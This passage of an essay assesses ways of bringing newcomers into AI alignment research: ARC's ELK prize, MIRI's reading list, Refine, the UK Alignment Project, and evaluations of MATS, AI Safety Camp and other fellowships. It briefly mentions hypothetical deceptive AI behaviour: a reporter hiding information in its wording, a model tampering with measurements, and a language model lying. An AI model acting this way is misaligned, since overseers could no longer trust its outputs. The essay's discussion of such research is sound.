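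2. The breaker asks how the training process would know that the world had changed only a little. The natural measure is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and adding the word "not" to a sentence is a small change with a large effect on its meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then jump about too.
3. The builder now needs a better measure of small changes. ARC had not found one that worked.

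A newcomer can follow this exchange without writing code or knowing much earlier research. Judging whether the breaker's example is fair is harder, and most entrants depended on ARC for that.

### What happened to the 197 proposals

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for any proposal that survived all the counterexamples ARC had published, so that breaking it required a new one. The proposal did not have to solve the problem, or even be new to ARC. ARC also encouraged "dumb" questions and offered brief feedback on rough outlines, if there was time.

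In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Karnofsky (2022), then co-head of Open Philanthropy, urged people to enter even if they did not want to work at ARC. He thought adding one move to a game that came with worked examples was much easier than tackling a whole research problem, but warned that most people would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. His own proposals took him 20 to 30 hours and would have won $15,000 had he been eligible.

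The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize. *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. An earlier and more open-ended contest, the AI Alignment Prize, drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds between 2017 and 2019, according to LessWrong. A definite question probably helped ARC attract more people, but so did more prize money and a larger field.

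The proposals were less varied than ARC had expected, and most explored approaches it had already considered. Sixteen of the 29 entries on its list of prizewinning ideas propose some version of rewarding the reporter when its answers are useful to another AI. The breaker replies that a reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words, or in made-up answers that nobody can check. ARC was still pleased with the quality of the proposals, and some contained arguments that were new to it. But if a contest is meant to produce new ways of seeing a problem, nearly 200 proposals that overlap this much may help far less than 200 independent attempts would.

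Several winners were already established in the field, including Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a team of three from DeepMind. Another winner, Jacob Hilton, had worked at OpenAI and is now ARC's executive director, according to MATS's profile *Jacob Hilton*. ARC ran the contest mostly to find people to hire, and his later career fits that purpose, though he might well have joined anyway.

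Marks is a better example of a newcomer. He was a doctoral student in pure mathematics at Harvard when he entered, and he joined MATS that summer. MATS's profile *Sam Marks* reports that he now leads a team at Anthropic that works on honesty and auditing models. Part of the team's work is detecting when a language model is lying, which is close to the question ARC asked. Two other winners, Adam Jermyn and Hoagy Cunningham, later worked on interpretability. Jermyn had been an astrophysicist, and Cunningham was first author of an influential 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders.

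Nobody seems to have followed up the 141 proposals that received nothing, and some effects would be hard to trace even with a survey. One entrant invited a friend to Berkeley to work on the problem, and the friend stayed and later took a research job at Anthropic. Another commented under *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that they had spent a lot of time on dead ends but learned a few basics of machine learning. They could not tell whether the dead ends reflected their fitness for the field.

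### From one open question to a scored task

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard. In the months after the contest, Xu put the chance of solving the problem in the worst case at about one in three. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center described its next idea, which was to look for signs that the predictor expects to see a diamond for an unusual reason. Other researchers turned parts of the problem into experiments. In 2023, for example, Redwood Research published datasets for testing whether a method can detect that a model has tampered with measurements.

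The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) problems have become much smaller, but not easy. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. Running a network on many random inputs is one way to estimate how well it performs. ARC wants to get an equally good estimate by analysing the network's weights, and would consider this a major breakthrough for one network with only 432 parameters.

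In 2026 ARC turned a related problem into an automatically scored contest, run with the company AIcrowd. Entrants receive the weights of a randomly generated network and a limit on computing power, and must estimate the average activity in the network's layers. The motive is that a capable AI might misbehave too rarely for testing to detect. The prizes total more than $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

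Anyone could enter up to 50 times a day without waiting for a researcher to read their work, which the 2022 contest could not offer. But a program can score well without anybody learning anything from it, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still needed its own judgement to recognise the kind of progress it wanted. It set aside $30,000 for the methods that most improve its understanding, and kept the right to choose the winners. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC has little interest in finely tuned constants or in opaque code that language models have optimised.

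### MIRI's reading list

MIRI spent much longer trying to bring newcomers into a theoretical agenda. Its research guide had them read textbooks on subjects such as set theory, logic and probability before MIRI's own papers. By 2019 MIRI had added a warning that it had only lightly updated the guide since 2015, and it directed readers to "Embedded Agency", an illustrated introduction by Demski and Scott Garrabrant.

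"Embedded Agency" (2018) argues that the usual theory of rational choice describes something like a person playing a video game, who stands outside the game, can hold a complete model of it and never has to reason about being part of it. A robot in the real world is made of the same material as its surroundings, is smaller than the world it has to understand, and can change itself. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the resulting confusions under four headings: how such an agent should decide, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can build a successor that keeps its goals, and how it can stop its own parts from working against it.

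One puzzle shows why choosing is difficult for an agent that can reason about its own program. The agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it decides by looking for proofs of what it would get from each choice. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the $5 gives it $5 and taking the $10 gives it nothing, so it takes the $5. Because it never takes the $10, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in ordinary logic, where any "if" statement with a false first half is true. The agent has made a bad choice without any mistake in its reasoning. A theorem about self-reference shows that such a proof exists for some agents of this kind.

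A reader can understand the puzzle of embedded agency in ten minutes and still have no idea how to work on it. In 2018, Garrabrant tried to give newcomers a way to start with sets of exercises on fixed-point theorems, the part of mathematics most closely connected with self-reference. The exercises have known answers, and a good undergraduate could do many of them. But they teach the mathematics, and someone could solve them all without learning whether embedded agency is a useful way to think about AI risk.

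MIRI does not seem to have published how many readers of its guide went on to do research. In 2024 it turned mainly to policy and public communication, and its theoretical team left. People who had spent years preparing to work on MIRI's agenda could still pursue it elsewhere, but with fewer colleagues and employers.

### Refine

In 2022, the London AI company Conjecture ran Refine, a programme that aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own rather than teach them an existing one. Conjecture looked for unusual thinkers and gave them time, discussion and feedback on their ideas, but no individual mentors.

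In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Adam Shimi (2022) scored the first cohort zero out of five against that aim. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established ones. One was still developing an agenda, another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the last wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

Shimi blamed several of his own decisions. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups connected with effective altruism and the rationalist community, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and a linguist or sociologist was unlikely to apply. He thought every participant still lacked at least one trait necessary for independent theoretical work, such as the ability to generate ideas or cope with the strain. He also wished he had begun with a quick tour of existing research and exercises in finding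 holes in it.

By other measures Refine did fairly well. Participants wrote about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and in an exit survey they all said the programme had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. Another researcher thought Shimi's standard was too harsh, since even a well-run programme should rarely expect to produce a completely new direction. A trial with five people over a few months was also too small to show whether the idea was wrong. But Shimi cancelled further cohorts partly because he had come to doubt the aim. He suspected that training people to find new directions postponed the harder question of what alignment research needed to do.

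### Experts who lack only the context

A professor of economics or physics has a different problem from most of these entrants. They already know how to do research, so an easy first project would waste their time. They may have tools that alignment researchers lack, but they don't know which alignment questions those tools could answer.

The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, tries to recruit specialists from other fields. The Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets out two broad challenges: preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and designing systems that do not try. The project's research agenda describes open problems field by field, including complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science, so a specialist can start from a familiar subject instead of reading years of forum posts.

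The fund began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their budgets, plans and explanations of how the work would reduce risk. It funded 60, an average of about £450,000 each if they shared the whole £27 million. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that grantees also get computing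 power and regular advice from the institute's scientists.

The economists with grants include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who work on mechanism design, the study of rules that produce good outcomes even when people have private information and their own aims. An AI that knows more than its overseers raises a similar difficulty, as the diamond story shows. Unlike with a human, an engineer can make an AI forget something, and the project will study how this could be used to shape the AI's behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford also received a grant, and are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

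It is too early to learn much from these grants. The institute has not reported how many of the 60 teams were new to alignment, and some clearly were not, such as LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. The number of outsiders still working on alignment after their grants end would be a better measure of the fund than the number who applied for half a million pounds. Experts may also choose whichever version of a problem suits their existing methods. Critics say the same of beginners, but it costs more when funded experts do it.

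### The misdirection argument

The critics' argument is that the devices in the earlier sections may attract people to the wrong work. It has two stated premises and one that usually goes unstated:

- newcomers go where entry is cheapest;
- the cheapest areas to enter are not necessarily the most important;
- enough newcomers stay where they started to change what the field works on.

If all three are true, then making some agendas easier to enter distorts the field, even if every individual newcomer benefits.

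Interpretability is the usual example, and the best figures come from MATS. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that 52 per cent of participants' final presentations featured interpretability. Mechanistic interpretability, which had the exercises, the library and the 200 problems, featured in 37 per cent. The organisers considered this too much and decided to rebalance the next cohort.

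| Research area | Share of participants, winter 2023-24 | Plan for summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations | 18% | 17% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% |

These figures fit the claim that newcomers go where entry is easy, but they don't prove it. MATS chooses the mentors and decides how many people each may take, so the shares partly reflect its decisions. Nanda alone had ten of the 63 participants. People may also have chosen interpretability because they wanted to work on the well-known teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Applicants for the following programmes still favoured interpretability over every other area, but so did the researchers who applied to be mentors, who didn't need beginners' exercises.

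ELK gives some support to the premise that easy entry attracts newcomers. After ARC reduced a difficult theory to a single task, junior researchers in Berkeley discussed it over meals and held weekend retreats on it. One participant later worried that this had led to less independent thinking. But the prizes and ARC's reputation also drew people, so ease of entry was only part of the attraction.

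An area of alignment research is easy to enter when the models are small, the software is good and experiments finish quickly. None of this depends on how much the area reduces the risk from AI. However, fast feedback also makes progress more likely. Karnofsky thought it was easy to spend years on "fake progress" in alignment theory because researchers get no feedback on whether an insight matters. A moderately important problem on which people can find their mistakes may deserve more newcomers than a vital one on which they can't, though this advantage shrinks as more people work on it.

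Newcomers can change the whole field if there are enough of them. MATS took about 60 people when it estimated that there were 500 technical safety researchers, and its organisers worried that supporting too many mentors of one kind could steer the field by accident. About 28 of the winter participants worked on interpretability. If they had all stayed in that area, they alone would have enlarged the field by more than 5 per cent.

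The organisers' response shows that a programme that controls admission can correct the balance. For winter 2024-25, 87 researchers applied to be mentors, and MATS accepted relatively few of those in interpretability. But its options were limited. When a reader urged it to support more work on governance, a staff member replied that they had approached 25 researchers in that area and only seven had expressed interest. Nobody has similar control over people who learn alone from free material, and they are likely to study whatever has the best exercises.

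### Whether the distortion corrects itself

Defenders of easy entry reply that someone who has learned to run experiments, notice bugs and write up results in interpretability can move to evaluations or control in a few weeks. Marks, for example, moved from a theoretical puzzle to interpretability and then to overseeing models. But Nanda, commenting on the MATS figures, said that in his experience participants often, but not always, want to stay in the area where they trained. The argument and the reply are therefore both partly right. Skills also seem likely to transfer better between experimental areas than between experiments and theory, since a year of activation patching gives little practice at inventing counterexamples.

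The other reply is that feedback corrects bad framings, as when poor results led Nanda's team to move away from sparse autoencoders. That correction probably reached newcomers with a mentor sooner than it reached those relying on an old list of problems.

An experiment can show that one interpretability tool is worse than another, but it can't easily show that interpretability deserves less effort than control, or that both address the wrong danger. Those disputes depend on what future AI systems will be like, and today's experiments provide only indirect evidence about that.

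### Whether to start with the whole problem

People who take the misdirection argument seriously often conclude that beginners should form their own view of the alignment problem before choosing a project. Karnofsky makes a version of this case, arguing that reasoning through a subject themselves helps people judge whom to trust and keeps them from simply absorbing the opinions of their social circle. Shimi also came to believe that theorists need a detailed model of the problem from the start, because mentors otherwise spend much of their time translating newcomers' ideas into something relevant.

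The case against starter problems is strongest in agendas where most of the work is deciding how to frame the problem. A newcomer who joins MIRI's or ARC's agenda without questioning its assumptions may work for years on a question that others consider irrelevant, without any failed experiments to alert them.

Nanda takes nearly the opposite view. He advises beginners to borrow someone else's research taste, and has argued that people can do good research without working out their own view of AI risk and that the pressure to form one can be stressful and unproductive. Beginners also have little basis for an opinion about the whole field. They haven't yet seen a plausible idea fail, so they can't easily tell a deep objection from a well-written one. After months of reading about strategy, they may just repeat the views of whichever author they found most persuasive, with more confidence than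 before.

The evidence doesn't settle whether newcomers should start with the whole alignment problem or a narrow part of it. Refine started with the whole problem and missed its target, but it had only five participants and other faults. ELK started with one narrow question, and at least one entrant found that working through it taught them why alignment is hard better than a general account would have. But many people who worked on ELK remained confused about how a solution would fit into a larger plan, or whether it would solve the whole alignment problem.

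Whether to examine an agenda's assumptions before trying a problem probably depends on how much a mistake would set someone back. In interpretability, a newcomer can borrow a question, work on it for two weeks and change direction without losing much. Someone about to begin a doctorate on embedded agency, or an economist about to commit a large grant to one model of AI behaviour, has more reason to examine the assumptions first. Even they may learn more by trying a small piece of the problem than by reading another overview, and the 20 to 30 hours Karnofsky spent on ELK is a reasonable amount of time for that.

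MATS used to give most participants a general alignment course before their research began. In winter 2023-24, it replaced the course with discussions of AI safety strategy during the research. For the next cohort, it planned to hold more of these discussions early on and make them optional.

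## Programmes that add a mentor

People who offer newcomers problem lists, code libraries and clear explanations assume that newcomers can learn research from what others have written down. In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who should have been able to learn this way, because they were trained experimenters with money and equipment, trying to copy a device that somebody had already built and described.

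### Lasers that nobody built from a paper

The device was the TEA laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. A gas laser needs an electric discharge spread evenly through the gas, but at normal air pressure the current tends to jump across in a single arc. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work at pressures above about half an atmosphere. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form and sent them across the beam rather than along it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

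For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at the seven British laboratories he found that had built or were building a TEA laser, then at the North American laboratories that had supplied their know-how. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had a working one, by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff. Twice, people told him about failed attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser.

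The experts often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow these instructions could not make them. But another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated that if the laboratories had talked to each other, it would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

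The written sources failed partly because their authors deliberately left things out. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contained enough to prove the result "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A later article was much more complete, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but one American laboratory that decided to follow it still began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements.

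Collins admitted that he had picked a case that suited his argument, a new field with a lot of hands-on work. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he described a slower case, in which Western scientists took until 1999 to repeat measurements on sapphire that Russian scientists had made about 20 years earlier. He blamed at least part of the delay on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and leave out of written accounts. Feynman's diagrams also spread mostly through people who had learned them from another user.

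Alignment researchers have an advantage over the laser builders because they can publish code that other people can run to get the same numbers. But the code does not record why the researcher chose that experiment, which earlier results they distrusted or what they gave up on. If a mentor adds something that written materials can't, it is probably this kind of judgement.

### What the mentor adds at MATS

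MATS calls itself the largest research fellowship in AI safety. Its autumn 2026 round lasts ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. MATS says it pays fellows $5,000 a month, gives them $8,000 a month for computing, and covers housing, meals and travel. Fellows also get an office, seminars, the company of other fellows and a research manager who checks on their progress. In winter 2023-24, the median participant had only two hours of contact a week with their mentor.

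Participants still valued those hours. Rocket and colleagues report that 38 per cent of the same cohort called mentorship the most valuable element of the programme, while about a quarter named no element as the most valuable. In a 2024 survey of earlier alumni, 72 per cent said that mentorship was the most valuable part or added a significant portion of the value, but 82 per cent said the same of their peers.

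The quality of mentoring varied a lot. MATS found that the mentors who added least were generally short of time or new to mentoring. One participant in winter 2023-24 had a remote mentor who, towards the end, met them for 20 to 30 minutes a week and gave hardly any help with the project. By contrast, an alumnus said the best thing about MATS was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", which is close to what Collins meant by tacit knowledge.

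The winter participants rated their own improvement on ten-point scales and reported average gains of 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.53 in depth of technical skill and 1.35 in research taste. The gain in taste was a little smaller than the gains in breadth and technical skill, which a newcomer could also get from reading and exercises. These ratings have the same weaknesses as the ones ARENA collects, and people are probably worse at judging their own taste than their own coding.

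Mentors' ratings may not show which skills a fellow improved. An unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS selection data, which MATS does not seem to have published officially, found that a mentor's scores for different skills mostly rose and fell together. If that is right, mentors were recording a general impression of each fellow.

### Nanda's training phase

Neel Nanda's part of the winter 2023-24 programme came closest to testing what a mentor adds to good teaching materials. He accepted 30 people into a remote training phase of about five weeks. For the first three weeks, they read papers such as *Toy Models of Superposition* together, programmed in pairs, listened to lectures and watched Nanda do research live. They spent the last two weeks on a research sprint in pairs.

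Nanda then chose ten people, mainly based on their work in the sprint. They continued the same projects for about ten more weeks with him as their mentor, and the other 20 did not. Both groups had the same preparation up to that point, so comparing their later work would give some idea of what the mentoring added. The comparison would probably overstate the benefit because the ten had also done better in the sprint, though any of the 20 who found another mentor would narrow the gap.

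No one seems to have published what became of the 20. Rocket and colleagues thought the training phase had probably been worthwhile for them too, and mention that many people chose to take it with no chance of a place afterwards. This shows that people wanted the training, but not how much they learned.

The trainees could watch an expert at work, so even with a follow-up, the training phase would not test written materials alone. The figure of ten out of 30 depended on how many places Nanda had, so it does not mean that the training failed the other 20.

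Nanda used the five-week training phase both to teach 30 people and to decide which of them to keep. A two-week sprint is much more like research than the general programming test that MATS was using at the time. Of the applicants who took that test, 15 per cent got a perfect score, compared with 40 per cent of those who were admitted.

### What MATS alumni did next

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni replied, or 46 per cent. Of those who replied, 78 per cent were doing alignment work and 68 per cent had published alignment research during or since the programme.

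The response rate implies about 157 alumni. About 56 of them said they were doing alignment work, so the true share was between 36 per cent, if none of the alumni who didn't respond were doing it, and 90 per cent, if all of them were. The 78 per cent combines the 49 per cent who were working or interning on alignment with the 29 per cent who were doing independent research, which doesn't require anyone to hire them. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post, which doesn't have to pass peer review.

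Seventy-eight per cent of these alumni told MATS that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and someone who says "possibly" may think there was only a small chance that MATS made the difference.

Thirty per cent of the alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, considers this possibly the most significant finding in the survey, since people that motivated are the most likely to have reached alignment research anyway. That may be true, but people may also have been willing to come unpaid because they could not get a comparable mentor anywhere else. Alumni also answered after they knew what the programme had done for them.

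The winter 2023-24 participants answered a similar question at the start of their programme, before hindsight could affect their answers. Without MATS, 24 per cent said they would most likely have done alignment research on their own, 13 per cent that they would have done it with another mentor, and 21 per cent that they would have worked on something else at a technology company. More than a third therefore expected to do alignment research anyway, most of them without a mentor.

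A more recent figure is higher. In a fundraising appeal for MATS's 2026 programmes, Ryan Kidd wrote for MATS that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety and that 10 per cent have founded safety organisations or teams. The appeal does not explain how MATS counted them, which makes the figure harder to check.

Clay's outside count, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, produced a similar number. He collected 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, and estimated that about 80 per cent of alumni were still working in AI safety. He had no formal definition of safety work and judged the profiles quickly by eye. He could also include only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it.

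If the estimate is roughly right, MATS does no better than average, which is odd. The nine programmes differ in length and purpose, and some focus on job placement rather than research. They may all be equally effective, or they may all select people who would have stayed in the field anyway. A figure for alumni alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Several programmes can also count the same success among their alumni's achievements. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, has said Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. AI Safety Camp's organisers list two of Apollo's founders and four of its staff among their own former participants. Both programmes may well have helped, but a funder who added up their achievements would count Apollo twice. Clay found nine people who had moved directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and about a fifth of the MATS alumni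 in his data had done at least one other fellowship.

Outcomes look even better among people whom MATS has selected twice. After the winter programme, 50 participants applied to continue their projects for a few more months, and 36 did. MATS reports that 61 per cent of the 36 were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and that 75 per cent had published their results in some form. But MATS chose them partly on the basis of mentors' endorsements and whether an outside funder had already agreed to support their research, and people with grants for safety research were already likely to be counted as successes.

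### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people into small online teams that spend weeks or months on a project and then write it up. It began in 2018 and costs far less to run than MATS. Mentors seem to have mattered less in its early years. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, which draws on interviews with participants, describes some mentors as little more than an occasional adviser and a useful proofreader, "not pointless, but not crucial". The camp later changed its format so that projects came from the mentors.

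The camp's organisers commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to assess its effect. Arb surveyed participants from all the camps and got 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. Because this was so few, it also looked up what had happened to 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Those camps, all held online, had taken place long enough ago for participants' later work to show.

Arb's researchers looked for people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that grew out of it. They found 21, then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since these people might have moved into safety without help. That left eight who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

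| How Arb counted | Result |
|---|---|
| First publication on AI or AI safety came after the camp | 21 of 101 (20.8%) |
| The same, without people who had earlier research experience | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 (16.7%) |
| The same, assuming it was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 (1.6%) |

Arb considered the second row the most reasonable and estimated, with 70 per cent confidence, that between 5 and 10 per cent of participants become safety researchers when they otherwise would not have. With only eight people, sampling error alone means the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent, even assuming the camp caused the change.

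To find the cost of each new researcher, Arb divided the camp's proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 by the number of researchers it would produce from about 100 participants a year:

$60,000 / (5% × 100) = $12,000

$300,000 / (10% × 100) = $30,000

These calculations give the $12,000 to $30,000 range in Arb's summary, but each combines a favourable assumption with an unfavourable one. The cost is $6,000 with the low budget and high success rate, and $60,000 with the high budget and low success rate. Arb reports all four figures, and the wider range better reflects how uncertain the cost is. For comparison, grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many people entering the field, averaged $53,000 for a year of private study and training.

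The estimate's main weakness is that it has no comparison group, as Arb partly recognises. People who apply to an AI safety camp are already interested in AI safety, and some would have published their first paper a year or two later anyway. The field was also growing fast in those years. Arb did not look up the applicants the camp rejected, so it couldn't say how many of them also published.

Some readers also objected because the camp had paid Arb for the assessment. Both of Arb's founders are on the camp's list of successes, and Arb gives one of them, Gavin Leech, as an example of a typical researcher the camp produced. An organiser replied that Leech had stayed out of the assessment and that the main evaluator had no connection with the camp.

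Another critic objected to counting researchers without judging their research. Only two of the papers the camp listed in a funding appeal were from after 2021, although a recent camp had 52 participants. Defenders answered that the list had only eight papers and that the camp was valuable mostly for what participants learned. A grant evaluator who reviewed the projects for a later camp found few of them promising and doubted that the earlier camps' record was still a good guide.

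Kidd questioned whether new researchers were the right thing to count, at least for MATS. Its applicants are usually committed to the field already, so it mainly tries to speed them up. In Kidd's view, their realistic alternative to MATS is to get a grant, move to a city with many researchers and hope that a mentor answers their emails.

Speeding people up can be worth as much as recruiting them. If a programme brings forward the research careers of 60 participants by six months each, the field gains 30 years of research. It gains the same amount if the programme recruits six people who would never have joined and each stays for five years. But there is little evidence for a six-month gain. In the 2024 alumni survey, 10 per cent of respondents said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent said by one to six months.

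The difference in aims also makes the costs hard to compare. Kidd puts the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800. If one fellow in four would not otherwise have entered the field, MATS would spend about $163,000 for each new researcher, several times Arb's figure for the camp. MATS would reply that it is paying mostly for speed and for stronger researchers, neither of which Arb tried to measure. Arb also points out that the programmes complement each other, since many people do the camp before MATS.

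### Fellowships since 2025

Anthropic started a fellowship in early 2025 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have now taken part. Fellows choose from projects that Anthropic's researchers propose and develop them with those researchers over four months. Anthropic gives fellows about $15,000 a month for computing. Applicants don't need a doctorate, a publication or any experience of machine learning.

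Over 65 per cent of the fellows have published work from their fellowship. The share was higher in the first cohort, at more than 80 per cent according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, perhaps because later fellows have had less time to finish. Stronger evidence that some fellows have become productive is that other people use their work. Petri, a tool that has one AI model question another, came out of the fellowship, and AuditBench later included it among the tools it compared.

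It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the fellows. The mentors supplied the original ideas and access to computing power that few newcomers could afford. A fellow who carries out a good idea well may not be able to think of the next one. Publications from after the fellowship, on questions the fellow chose, would be better evidence of that ability.

Over 35 per cent of past fellows went on to join Anthropic full-time, which shows that the company's researchers wanted to keep a good share of these newcomers after watching them work. It is less clear how much the training contributed, because four months of working together also let Anthropic assess the fellows thoroughly, and it would presumably have hired some of them without the programme. The figure also depends on how many staff Anthropic needed.

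SPAR, at the other end of the range, is remote and part-time and pays no stipend, so it can take far more people, about 300 in one round. Clay found that 13 people had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, more than between MATS and any other programme. SPAR therefore seems to be partly a stepping stone to MATS, either because people learn enough there to get in or because it gives them a reference and something to put on the application.

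Little published evidence distinguishes between those possibilities. Kairos, the organisation that runs SPAR, recently raised $50 million. According to Thomas-Walters, it supported its case with what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. LASR Labs, a smaller research programme, advertises that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but has not published a report supporting the figure. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, says that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not define such a role or give the number of graduates.

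Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, checked what 17 talent programmes had published, including MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp, ARENA and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a comparison group or a follow-up of the people it rejected. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. Better-funded programmes tended to publish less detail, and AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest, was the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published all of it. Kidd suggested that the camp needed the assessment because it was struggling to raise money.

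More evidence may exist in private. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has investigated MATS in detail several times but has not released the investigations.

### Following the people who just missed

Mentored programmes are selective. MATS admitted 15 per cent of its 429 applicants in winter 2023-24, and some mentors accepted fewer than 3 per cent of theirs. Rocket and colleagues wrote that they would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because mentors' time was scarce. They also described the applicants who narrowly missed admission as generally quite talented.

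This selection has some value of its own. MATS found in its 2025 interviews with employers and funders that safety organisations were extremely selective in hiring, and it recommended, among other things, that programmes give employers standardised evaluations by mentors. A mentor who has watched someone work for ten weeks knows things that don't appear on a CV, so a programme may help employers choose well even if its fellows learn nothing. But a programme that works this way adds fewer researchers to the field than its placement figures suggest, because a fellow who gets a post that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled doesn't increase the total.

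Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above a programme's cut-off with those just below it, to separate the programme's effect from the effect of choosing good people. Both groups had nearly the same scores, so they should be almost equally able on average, and a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. The programmes already have the scores, and jobs and publications are mostly public, so nobody would need to fill in a survey, although the programmes would have to protect applicants' privacy.

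The method works best when small differences in score mean little, and there is some sign that this is true. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who looked back at early impressions of 60 junior people in AI safety. Later ratings typically differed from the first by more than a point on a ten-point scale. One of the two who turned out strongest had at first seemed below average.

Small numbers would limit any comparison between people offered places and people on the waiting list. Suppose that 80 per cent of the roughly 120 people to whom MATS offered places in summer 2026, and 60 per cent of the 63 or so on its waiting list, were working in AI safety 18 months later. The gap would be 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A study of that size could detect a large effect but would probably miss a five-point effect. Thomas-Walters therefore suggests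 combining the data from several programmes.

People also disagree about whether the applicants near the cut-off are the ones who matter. A commenter who had rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, which runs short courses on AI safety, thought that the best three people in a group of 15 often achieved more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the fifteenth and sixteenth candidates would not show how much the course had helped those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are the most likely to succeed without the course, so it may help those near the cut-off most. Neither had data on this.

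Others wanted MATS to go further and choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Kidd resisted this because the mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, the results would take six to eighteen months to appear, and he expects very capable AI so soon that he did not want to weaken even one cohort. Those are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to applicants MATS has already rejected.

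Researchers in other fields have done this kind of study. Thijs Bol and colleagues (2018) compared young Dutch scientists who narrowly won an early-career grant with those who narrowly missed one. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much research funding. A grant comes with no teaching, so much of this advantage probably came from the money and having won. A similar result for MATS would show that getting in helps people's careers, but not that the mentor taught them anything.

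Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee (2018) came closer to separating the two in a study of Start-Up Chile, a government programme for new companies. All the companies it accepted got cash and office space, and some also got business training that included regular meetings with advisers. Companies that only just qualified for the training later did better than those that only just missed it. The researchers found no sign that the cash and office space helped on their own.

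Alignment programmes could run the same comparison wherever some people get everything except the mentor. The 20 people who finished Nanda's training phase but did not continue are one such group. Participants whose mentors were barely involved are another, though less clear-cut. In response to the audit, ML4Good published an impact assessment it had previously shown only to funders, and it aims to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

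## What newcomers cost senior researchers

An experienced researcher who spends an afternoon mentoring a newcomer can't spend it on research. This would be true even if a programme followed its rejected applicants for comparison and found that mentoring makes a large difference. Little of mentors' time appears in any budget. MATS's mentors, for example, are volunteers.

### Where the hours go

| Cost | What makes it grow | Example |
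|---|---|---|
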